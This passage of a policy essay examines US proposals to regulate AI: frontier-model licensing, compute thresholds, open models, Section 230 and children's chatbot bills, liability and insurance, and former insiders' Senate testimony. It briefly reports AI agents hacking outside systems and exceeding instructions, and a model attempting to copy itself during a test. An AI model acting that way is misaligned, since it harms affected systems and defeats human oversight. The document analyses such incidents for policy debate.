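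Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for AI approval exist yet, though they don't think the obstacles are permanent. The drug system took most of a century to develop, along with the statistics and clinical methods it relies on. They suggest that regulators could use lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, to learn what a stricter system would need. However, regulators may not have a century to develop a system for AI.

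### What a license can do when tests are unreliable

Imperfect tests can still catch some dangerous models. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator's veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably wants stronger evidence than they do. A company that expects to need approval for its next product also has a reason to be honest about the current one.

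The hardest question is what to do when test results are unclear. Anderljung and colleagues would sort models into four groups. Developers could release a model freely if severe harm was very unlikely. If tests found no severe danger but left serious doubts, developers could release the model under closer monitoring, perhaps for 12 months. If only some uses were dangerous, developers would have to block those uses. They could not release a model with severe risks that nobody could reliably control.

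Under this system, a model whose dangers the tests miss would reach the public. Marcus would require developers to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. His rule would let fewer dangerous models through, but it might also block many safe ones, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model has no dangerous abilities. Better tests would make this choice easier, but Congress would still have to decide whether it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one.

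Safety tests can miss dangers. This is a serious problem if a license treats a passed test as proof of safety, but less so if the license also requires protection against theft, monitoring after release and a way to withdraw the model quickly. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment every three months or so.

### How long a fixed licensing line would last

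Supervision is easier with fewer developers. In 2023, only a few companies could afford to train the most capable models, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the cost of reaching the frontier was rising fast. But the cost of matching an existing model falls over time, as researchers find better methods and chips improve.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made the falling cost of training one of their main objections. They cited image recognition, where the cost of training a system to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. Training Falcon took 384 chips and 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly rental prices they quoted, though customers who rent in bulk usually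 pay less.

Suppose Congress requires a license for any model trained with more than 100 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, a threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as an example. A company then spends $300 million to train a model with three times that much computing, so it needs a license. The model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The table shows how the computing needed for an equally capable model would change if chip prices stayed the same.

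| Rate of improvement | Time until the model needs no license | Computing needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in seven years, as in image recognition | 24 months | 59 trillion trillion operations | $59 million |
| Twofold every year, Amodei's 2023 estimate | 19 months | 38 trillion trillion operations | $38 million |
| Twofold every eight months | 13 months | 13 trillion trillion operations | $13 million |

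The last rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 estimated progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. They thought the true period could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Even at the slowest rate in the table, another company could train the same dangerous model without a license after about two years. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further, but would not change the number of operations.

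Congress could lower the licensing threshold over time, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would do so automatically as new models did better on standard tests. At the eight-month rate, the threshold would drop to about 4.4 trillion trillion operations after three years, and anyone spending more than $4.4 million on training would need a license. That would still cover the dangerous model, but it would also require many startups and perhaps some universities to get licenses.

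They also suggested licensing only models likely to be more capable than any already known to be safe. This would exempt more models as regulators learned more. But someone would have to judge how capable a model will be before it exists, and a smaller model with a better algorithm might surpass a larger one.

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would delay the danger by "a few years" at most. They may be right, but a few years could be very useful if governments use the time to build defenses, for example by making companies screen orders for custom DNA.

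Falling costs make a fixed compute threshold unworkable, and in the long run they would prevent licensing from keeping any ability rare. They are less of a problem for a license meant to examine new abilities when they first appear, because at that point probably only a few rich companies can produce them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that criminals would ignore the law. Regulators could watch data centers for unlicensed training, but as training costs fell, they would have to watch more customers and get more countries to cooperate. A $300 million training run is much easier to notice than a $13 million one. This difficulty is a good reason not to rely on licensing alone. But the companies most likely to create a dangerous new ability first are large, easy to find, and have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

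### Openly released models

Amodei had warned the senators that a company loses control of a model after publishing it. Anderljung and colleagues described how quickly copies can spread even when a developer tries to limit them. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

A compute threshold creates another gap, because a developer could publish a model trained with slightly less computing than the limit and someone else could train it further, past the limit. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. These rules would probably affect many developers who don't intend to build anything dangerous.

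Restricting publication can also make AI less safe. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that experience in computer security favors dealing with weaknesses openly. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all. They also worried that employers using the same model to screen résumés might all reject the same person. Guha and colleagues added that much of what researchers know about these systems comes from open models, so rules that burden open research could leave regulators knowing less.

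Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open models can be a public good. They compared temporarily restricting dangerous ones to keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. The comparison works only if a fix is coming. If a model can help people make a pandemic virus and nobody knows how to remove that ability for good, the restriction may have to be permanent.

Licensing cannot recall models that are already public, but it can still cover future open models. The regulator must decide before a model is published and should assume that some users will remove the safeguards. For the most dangerous models, this would amount to a ban on publication.

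### Whether a public authority would judge better

A regulator may know less about AI than OpenAI and still make better decisions about OpenAI's models. The company profits from an early release, while the public bears much of the risk. A regulator that can see the company's evidence but doesn't share its profits has less reason to ignore signs that a model is unsafe.

But the regulator has to be able to understand the evidence, and nothing comparable to the system for supervising banks exists for AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators collect hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter.

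An agency that can't describe its own software will find it hard to judge OpenAI's, and the government has had trouble keeping track of its own AI. Guha and colleagues describe how about 30 Stanford students took more than a year to list the ways federal agencies were using it. A 2020 presidential order then required agencies to publish such lists themselves, and at best half of those known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left its facial recognition system off its list.

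The number of staff a licensing agency needs depends on what it licenses. Bank examiners supervise thousands of institutions, but a license limited to the most advanced models might cover fewer than ten companies. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted to license models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, which would require many more people with a wider range of expertise. The Food and Drug Administration already has some of that expertise. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and Guha and colleagues warn that a single AI agency might duplicate such work.

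A narrow license would be easier to run but would address fewer harms. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing alone is insufficient, especially if it applies only above a certain level of capability. Lack of staff is thus a strong argument against the framework's broad license, but a weaker one against licensing a few companies and setting separate rules for everyone else.

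Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends requiring incident reports and outside audits, which would let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims with far fewer new staff than licensing would require. These measures would be useful with or without licensing, but on their own they would not let the government stop a release.

### Regulatory capture and protection for big companies

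Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. If the only people who understand the technology work for the companies, the regulator will depend on them for information and may gradually adopt their views. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would not remove this dependence.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought that AI companies' lobbying for licenses was itself a form of regulatory capture. They feared that licensed companies would gain more influence over policy and dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* has many company employees among its authors, which shows how much this debate relies on the industry's own experts, though it doesn't show that the paper's arguments are wrong.

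Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher probability that a state will require health care licenses, and studies in which licensing improved the quality of care. So licensing may protect the public even if the people who benefit from it lobby for it.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulatory capture was a risk. They suggested consulting many groups, using independent experts, moving officials between roles, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. Most of these measures would help any AI regulator, but the risk is greater with licensing because a company can gain a lot if the regulator refuses its competitors a license.

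Licensing may help big companies even if the regulator is honest, because they can more easily afford the paperwork. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that a new medicine costs a median of $1.1 billion to develop, and describe the drug industry as notorious for limited competition. They worry that licensing would concentrate AI in a few large companies too.

How much licensing would hold back smaller competitors depends on the training cost at which Congress requires a license. A company that can spend $300 million on one training run can probably afford to apply, and the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out at that level. If the threshold were as low as $4.4 million, the application could be a serious obstacle. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments help smaller developers with the costs.

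Critics often say both that licensing is impossible to enforce and that it would crush competition. A badly designed license could have both faults at once, because it could stop honest startups while criminals and foreign laboratories ignored it. This is most likely if the license covers cheap models, which are hard to detect and within the budgets of small companies.

### Refusing a license in practice

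A company refused a license will probably go to court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how a licensing law might fare there. The First Amendment's protection of free speech may extend in part to AI models or their output, but the paper concludes that this would not rule out regulation. It also argues that a developer with a legal interest in its model would be entitled to fair procedures, so the government must define clearly when that interest arises, which the framework does not do.

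Senators were still considering a government veto in September 2026, when John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

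Nobody had published the bill's text when Stan wrote about it, so it was unclear whether companies would have to wait for permission before releasing a model. A slow or understaffed regulator would delay the release of safe models if companies needed a license, but it could let dangerous models out if the government only had the power to block releases.

### Falling behind China

China might get ahead if American companies have to wait for permission and Chinese companies don't. Guha and colleagues raise this concern, and Altman raised a version of it in 2025 when he opposed requiring government approval before release. The length of the wait matters. The Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018. The computing needed to match an existing language model would more than halve in that time, according to an estimate by Ho and colleagues.

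The effect of a license also depends on whether it covers training or only release. A company waiting for permission to release one model can still use it internally and train the next, so it loses sales but not necessarily its technical lead, while a company waiting for permission to train could lose both. Security conditions would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal American models, which might even help the United States keep its lead.

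American companies might also move abroad to avoid a license. To address this, Anderljung and colleagues proposed applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever the developer is based. Few companies would want to give up American customers. But a foreign developer could still train a dangerous model and release it elsewhere, and the harm could reach the United States.

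Other countries might copy strict American rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe used to regulate medicines less strictly than the United States and later moved toward the American approach. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for public AI services that could influence opinion, although its officials are concerned largely with political content. Neither example shows that China would accept the same limits on dangerous abilities as the United States. Carpenter and Ezell think common rules matter much more for AI than for medicines because harm from AI can spread so easily.

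The strongest objection to licensing itself is that it could put developers behind competitors who face no similar rules. If such a competitor is only a few months behind, a delay long enough to fix a serious danger may also be long enough to lose the lead. A short review before release would be much easier to defend than a long wait for permission to train.

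## Lawsuits, Section 230 and the protection of children

The second part of the framework would make AI companies pay for harm after it happens. Blumenthal and Hawley have introduced several bills that would make companies liable in court for harm, but none to license AI developers.

Americans can already sue over many injuries under state tort law, which is mostly judge-made. Someone hurt by a company usually has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would add enforcement by the oversight body and private rights of action, which let people sue under a statute without waiting for a public authority. Both would apply when an AI system breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes another harm that a court can recognize. The senators also wanted Congress to prohibit some harms directly,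 such as sexually explicit deepfakes of real people who haven't consented.

A company that expects to pay $5 million in damages for a fault has a reason to spend up to $5 million preventing it, and no official has to tell it how. Senators from both parties argued in September 2026 that liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

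### How Section 230 works

If a man falsely writes on Facebook that his neighbor is a thief, the neighbor can sue the man for defamation but cannot sue Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the post and left it up. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. The law does not protect services from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

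Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for information provided by "another information content provider", and the dispute over chatbots is whether their output qualifies. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If ChatGPT invents a criminal conviction for someone, no other person wrote the accusation, and OpenAI built the system that did. On this reading, OpenAI is at least partly responsible and has no immunity. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, have both taken this view.

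AI companies can reply that a model's output comes from other people's writing and from the user's request. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from websites, and a chatbot that accurately repeats a newspaper's false story does something similar. A user might also paste in a libelous letter and ask for better grammar. The case for immunity is fairly good in these examples but poor when the model makes something up, so a court could rule differently on two sentences in the same conversation.

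In May 2023, when Lindsey Graham asked whether OpenAI was relying on anything like Section 230, Altman said he didn't think so. In November 2025, however, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, over his conversations with ChatGPT.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The company had invoked the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The ruling was not based on Section 230, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January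 2026.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023) noted that legal experts and lawmakers had questioned whether Section 230 immunity covered AI-created works. On June 14, 2023, four weeks after Altman's testimony, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to settle the question by denying AI that immunity. Blumenthal called it "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Hawley's office.

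The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), a bill less than a page long, would remove an online service's Section 230 immunity if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. This would apply to civil suits and criminal charges in state or federal court.

The bill would have removed a defense but created no new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under some other law. Its sponsors nevertheless said in their summary that it would empower people harmed by generative AI to sue. The bill would not have helped Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled against him in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the text and Walters hadn't shown that it damaged him.

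For other people, it might have gone much too far. The senators defined generative AI as any system "capable of generating" new text, images or other media. Many language models meet that definition even when they are doing something else, such as ranking posts or detecting spam. If Facebook used one to rank the man's lie about his neighbor, the neighbor could argue that the conduct involved generative AI and that Facebook had therefore lost its immunity, even though a human wrote the lie. A judge might reject this argument if the AI had little to do with the harm, but Facebook would have to litigate the point first.

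Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* argued that the bill was so poorly drafted that it would make a mess of the whole internet. Groups that seldom agree also opposed it. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity warned of damage to free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* said the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it began.

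The innovation argument is hard to reconcile with the view that Section 230 never covered chatbots. If that view is right, developers could already be sued in this way, and the bill would only have spared plaintiffs a long argument about immunity. The warning about ordinary websites is stronger, but the senators could have addressed much of it by limiting the bill to content generated by the service's own AI.

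On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. He said no committee had considered the bill, and although he agreed that Section 230 was too broad, he wanted to reform it without heavy-handed government involvement in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Hawley answered that he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents.

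Hawley also complained that technology companies "censor the living daylights" out of people they dislike, according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from his office. His bill would have done little to stop this, because it kept the clause protecting services that remove posts in good faith.

Since one objection was enough to block the bill, the episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it. The bill died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *US S1993*.

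### Personal data and copyrighted works

The senators' next bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, did create a right to sue. They introduced it on July 21, 2025. Blumenthal said consumers needed "legal tools" to make their rights real without "relying on government enforcement alone", according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office.

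Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), anyone who uses a person's covered data without express prior consent would owe that person damages. The amount would be $1,000, the person's actual loss, or three times the profit from the data, whichever is greatest, and a court could add punitive damages and legal fees. A company that trained a model on the work of a million writers without asking would therefore owe at least $1 billion, even if no writer could prove a loss.

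In the official text from the U.S. Congress, covered data includes copyrighted work, whether or not the author has registered it. This matters because American authors normally have to register a work before they can sue for copyright infringement, and few people register their blog posts or family photographs.

The senators also tried to limit the ways companies could avoid liability. Companies often write terms of service that send disputes to private arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group, but neither term would be enforceable under their proposal. A company could defend itself by proving consent, but consent would not count if the company obtained it by deception or made people agree to more data use than the product reasonably needed. A company also could not disclose the names of third parties only through a link to a privacy policy. States could give people stronger rights.

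The bill's scope is a problem, much as it was for the 2023 bill. Covered data also includes IP addresses, which websites routinely record to function, and liability is not limited to AI companies. A small online shop that logged 5,000 visitors without express consent might face claims for $5 million. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, expects the bill to affect almost anyone who handles personal data in the United States. The site lists no action since the senators introduced the bill and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will expire with this Congress in early January 2027.

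### AI companions and children

The GUARD Act has advanced further than either of the other bills. Hawley introduced it on October 28, 2025, with Blumenthal and 18 other senators. On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley’s office. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, reported that Maria Raine and Megan Garcia were among the parents watching and that more than 400 parents had written to the committee.

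The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show persistent affection, take part in emotional disclosures by the user, or present itself as a character, a sentient being or a social entity.

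Companies that offer AI companions would have to freeze every existing account until the user proved he or she was an adult. A government ID or a bank's age record could count as proof, but typing in a birth date would not. All chatbots, not only companions, would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and could not present themselves as doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals.

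The bill would also create two crimes. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or give them sexually explicit material, and the other covers chatbots that induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or violence. A company would be guilty if it made the chatbot available to the public while knowing of the problem or recklessly disregarding it. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offense, up from $100,000 in the original bill. The same maximum would apply to each civil violation, such as letting a child use an AI companion.

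A company's total penalty would depend on what counts as one violation, which the senators did not specify. If each child counts as one, a company that admitted 10,000 children could be fined up to $2.5 billion. If a faulty age check counts as a single violation however many children get through, the limit is $250,000, a negligible amount for a large company.

Three months before he sponsored the GUARD Act, Blumenthal warned against relying on government enforcement, but the bill would not let parents sue. The US attorney general could seek penalties and restitution, while state attorneys general could only seek court orders to stop violations. Families would still depend on state law to sue, as Garcia did, and the bill preserves state laws that protect users at least as well. At the committee meeting, Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'", according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan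 Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

The main objection is that the ban would cover much more than companions. EFF argued that the original definition would easily cover ChatGPT, and that the rules for chatbots might even cover Google's search summaries. The committee partly addressed this by dropping age checks for ordinary chatbots and tightening the definition of a companion. But a 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT about a painful breakup is making an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply might well simulate emotional interaction. OpenAI could respond by making every user prove their age or by making ChatGPT colder, and neither would obviously help the 15-year-old. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* also reported that privacy advocates criticized the bill's broad language.

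*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) rejects age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas carried over from social media, and favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Parental controls depend on parents knowing there is a problem, though, and a child may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out.

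The GUARD Act has been waiting for a full Senate vote since May 11, 2026, the date of the last action listed on the tracking site Bill Sponsor. Blumenthal's better-known Kids Online Safety Act cleared a Senate committee in August, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026).

### Rogue agents

By the fall of 2026, Congress was discussing liability for much larger harms. AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their agents hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley held a hearing about this on September 30 in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that someone who recklessly builds a product should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room.

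Hawley and Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other Democratic senator, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

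The White House also preferred lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at Hawley's hearing that hacking laws may require proof of intent because Congress wrote them for human criminals. If an agent breaks into a bank and nobody intended it to, a prosecutor may have nobody to convict. Ohm was more hopeful about civil courts, where judges have long adapted old principles to new situations. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

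Blumenthal also promoted the evaluation bill at the same hearing. He has wanted both testing and liability since his first AI hearing. The case for having both is strongest when the possible harm is very large.

### Paying for a catastrophe

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that which system would lead companies to take the right amount of care depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

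A company tends to know its own product better than an official does, so it usually makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and hold it liable if they fail. OpenAI, for example, knows far more about its models than any agency. But liability only makes a company guard against dangers it can foresee, and AI developers admit that they don't fully understand their models.

Liability also costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator must examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. The savings are large when overseeing the thousands of businesses that use AI, but much smaller when overseeing the few companies that develop the most capable models.

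A lawsuit may be unlikely even after a disaster. Shavell had in mind harms such as pollution, where many people each lose a little, the illness appears years later, or nobody can trace the cause. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice would also be hard to trace. Investigators would have to find the person who made the virus and then get the conversation from the AI company. If that person had used an open model on a private computer, there might be no record. The developer would also argue that the murderer was to blame rather than the software.

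The greatest difficulty with lawsuits is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $1 trillion. But the company's expected payment is at most 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

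| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm at 1 percent | Most the company can expect to pay | Share of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

Suppose that a year of extra safety work would cost $50 billion and remove the risk completely. The work would be well worth the money to the public, since it would prevent an expected loss 20 times as large. But the company would be spending $50 billion to avoid an expected payment of $10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits would not persuade it to do the work. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because it makes a case easier to win but doesn't increase the amount the company can pay. The expected payment would probably be even smaller than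 $10 billion, because a disaster would also make the company's shares collapse.

The example leaves out other motives. Executives live in the same world as everyone else and presumably don't want to destroy it. But that is a reason to trust their judgment, and liability does little to strengthen it.

### Insurance and near misses

One reply is to make AI companies buy insurance. An insurer would charge more for a riskier model, so the company would pay some of the cost before any accident. The insurer could also demand tests and inspections before issuing a policy. American nuclear plants already work partly this way. Their owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any reactor has a serious accident.

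Insurance does not close the gap between the expected payment and the expected harm. If the company in the example had to buy $500 billion of cover, the total available for victims would rise to $1.5 trillion, and the expected payment would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion, still only 1.5 percent of the expected harm. Full cover is impossible because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together had well under $1 trillion of capital in 2025. The nuclear fund holds only about $16 billion, and Congress capped the industry's liability at that level.

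Insurance may be more useful as a private form of inspection. An insurer with billions at stake would want to know what a model can do and could refuse to cover it. If the law forbade release without insurance, that refusal would work like a regulator's veto. But the insurer would need the same unreliable tests as a regulator, and would care only about losses up to its policy limit.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed letting courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had money.

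In the example, $990 billion of the expected harm would go unpaid. If about 100 near misses could be expected for each 1 percent chance of catastrophe, courts could cover that amount by adding $9.9 billion to the damages for each near miss. A company facing such awards would have a strong reason to fix the first fault it found. If only five near misses were likely, courts would have to add $198 billion to the damages for each, and the five awards together would take almost everything the company owned.

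A jury would have to estimate how close the world had come to an event that didn't happen, and two honest experts might differ by a factor of 1,000. The Constitution also limits punitive damages, which the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm. If a rogue agent did $10 million of damage to a hospital, punitive damages would normally be at most about $90 million, less than a hundredth of what the calculation requires.

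Some of the most informative near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself during a test, would never reach a court because they injure nobody. Weil's method therefore works best where small accidents happen before large ones and have the same causes. This might be true of agents that exceed their instructions, since companies have already seen many minor cases. It is less likely to be true of biological weapons, because the first successful attack might already be catastrophic.

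Shavell proposed using liability and regulation together. Regulators can set a minimum standard for harms too large for a company to pay for, and lawsuits can give companies a reason to exceed it. Congress would then have to decide whether a company that meets the standard can still be sued. Under current American law, patients can often sue over a drug's warning label even though the Food and Drug Administration approved it, but federal law blocks many state-law claims about the design of medical devices that went through the agency's strictest review.

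The framework does not settle whether a license would protect an AI company from lawsuits. Stan reported that the bill senators were negotiating in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the final bill also overrode state tort law, families like the Raines and the Garcias could lose the claims they rely on, unless Congress gave them a federal right to sue.

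## Former insiders on why company promises were not enough

Courts and regulators can address a danger inside an AI company only after they learn about it, and the company's staff usually know first. On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal questioned four people who had worked at large AI companies or helped govern one. In *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his office said the hearing would explore ways to protect consumers from AI's harms. Much of the testimony was about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whether the public could trust companies to build it.

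Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in his office and promised safeguards, including red teams, which attack a system to find its faults. He now thought AI companies were cutting corners in a "gold rush". Hawley said that earlier witnesses from the industry had always seemed to have a financial interest in what they said, and that these four witnesses had less reason to make things sound better than they were.

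Former insiders can have grievances. Google fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Helen Toner and other OpenAI board members dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week and she left the board. These histories don't make the testimony false, but they are reasons to separate what the witnesses saw from what they concluded.

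### What the witnesses had seen

William Saunders gave the most specific evidence. He resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there studying how people can understand and control AI systems. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4, though he did not say that anyone had.

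He had also belonged to the Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems that might outwit their supervisors. He said the team had to work things out as it went along, and that its leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that. By the time of the hearing, the team no longer existed.

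Toner wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, her duty of confidentiality limited her answer, so she gave two examples that journalists had already reported, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. In the first, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then acknowledged that the board approved the tests only afterward. In the second, OpenAI launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event, and some staff complained that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Toner knew about the launch only secondhand because she had already left the board.

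Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before release, and asked Toner if it was accurate. She said that one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the question was "how much is enough", who decides, and what incentives drive them. Her answer implies that a company can keep its promise to test and still test too little.

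Hawley also quoted her earlier statement that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI had concluded that the board did not dismiss him over product safety concerns.

David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on teams that dealt with election interference and responsible AI. Harris (2024) reported in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that neither team still existed. He told Blumenthal about an acquaintance who avoided such teams because nothing happened when their members did their job well, which left them with nothing to show in a performance review.

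Mitchell had met the same problem at Google, where she started a team on the ethics of AI. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, explained that promotions and raises went to people who launched things. She and her colleagues therefore turned a safety practice into something they could launch by inventing the model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards are now common in the industry, so people inside a company can sometimes use its incentives to promote safety. But a model card takes little work to produce and doesn't delay a release by much.

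None of the companies testified. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that a committee of its board would oversee safety independently of management and could delay releases. Saunders said he expected the company to say it was improving, but that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

### How soon human-level AI might come

The witnesses' forecasts deserve less weight than their accounts of what they had seen. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, reported that many people in the leading companies thought they could build AGI within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three. She gave no date of her own. Blumenthal picked out the shortest estimate, as he had in July 2023, and called one to three years "the latest prediction".

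Saunders thought someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, by September 2027. He later estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. He worried about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people create new biological weapons. He said that o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left OpenAI seven months before and was citing a finding the company had published itself. That finding is evidence that OpenAI's tests could detect a danger, although he feared they would miss others.

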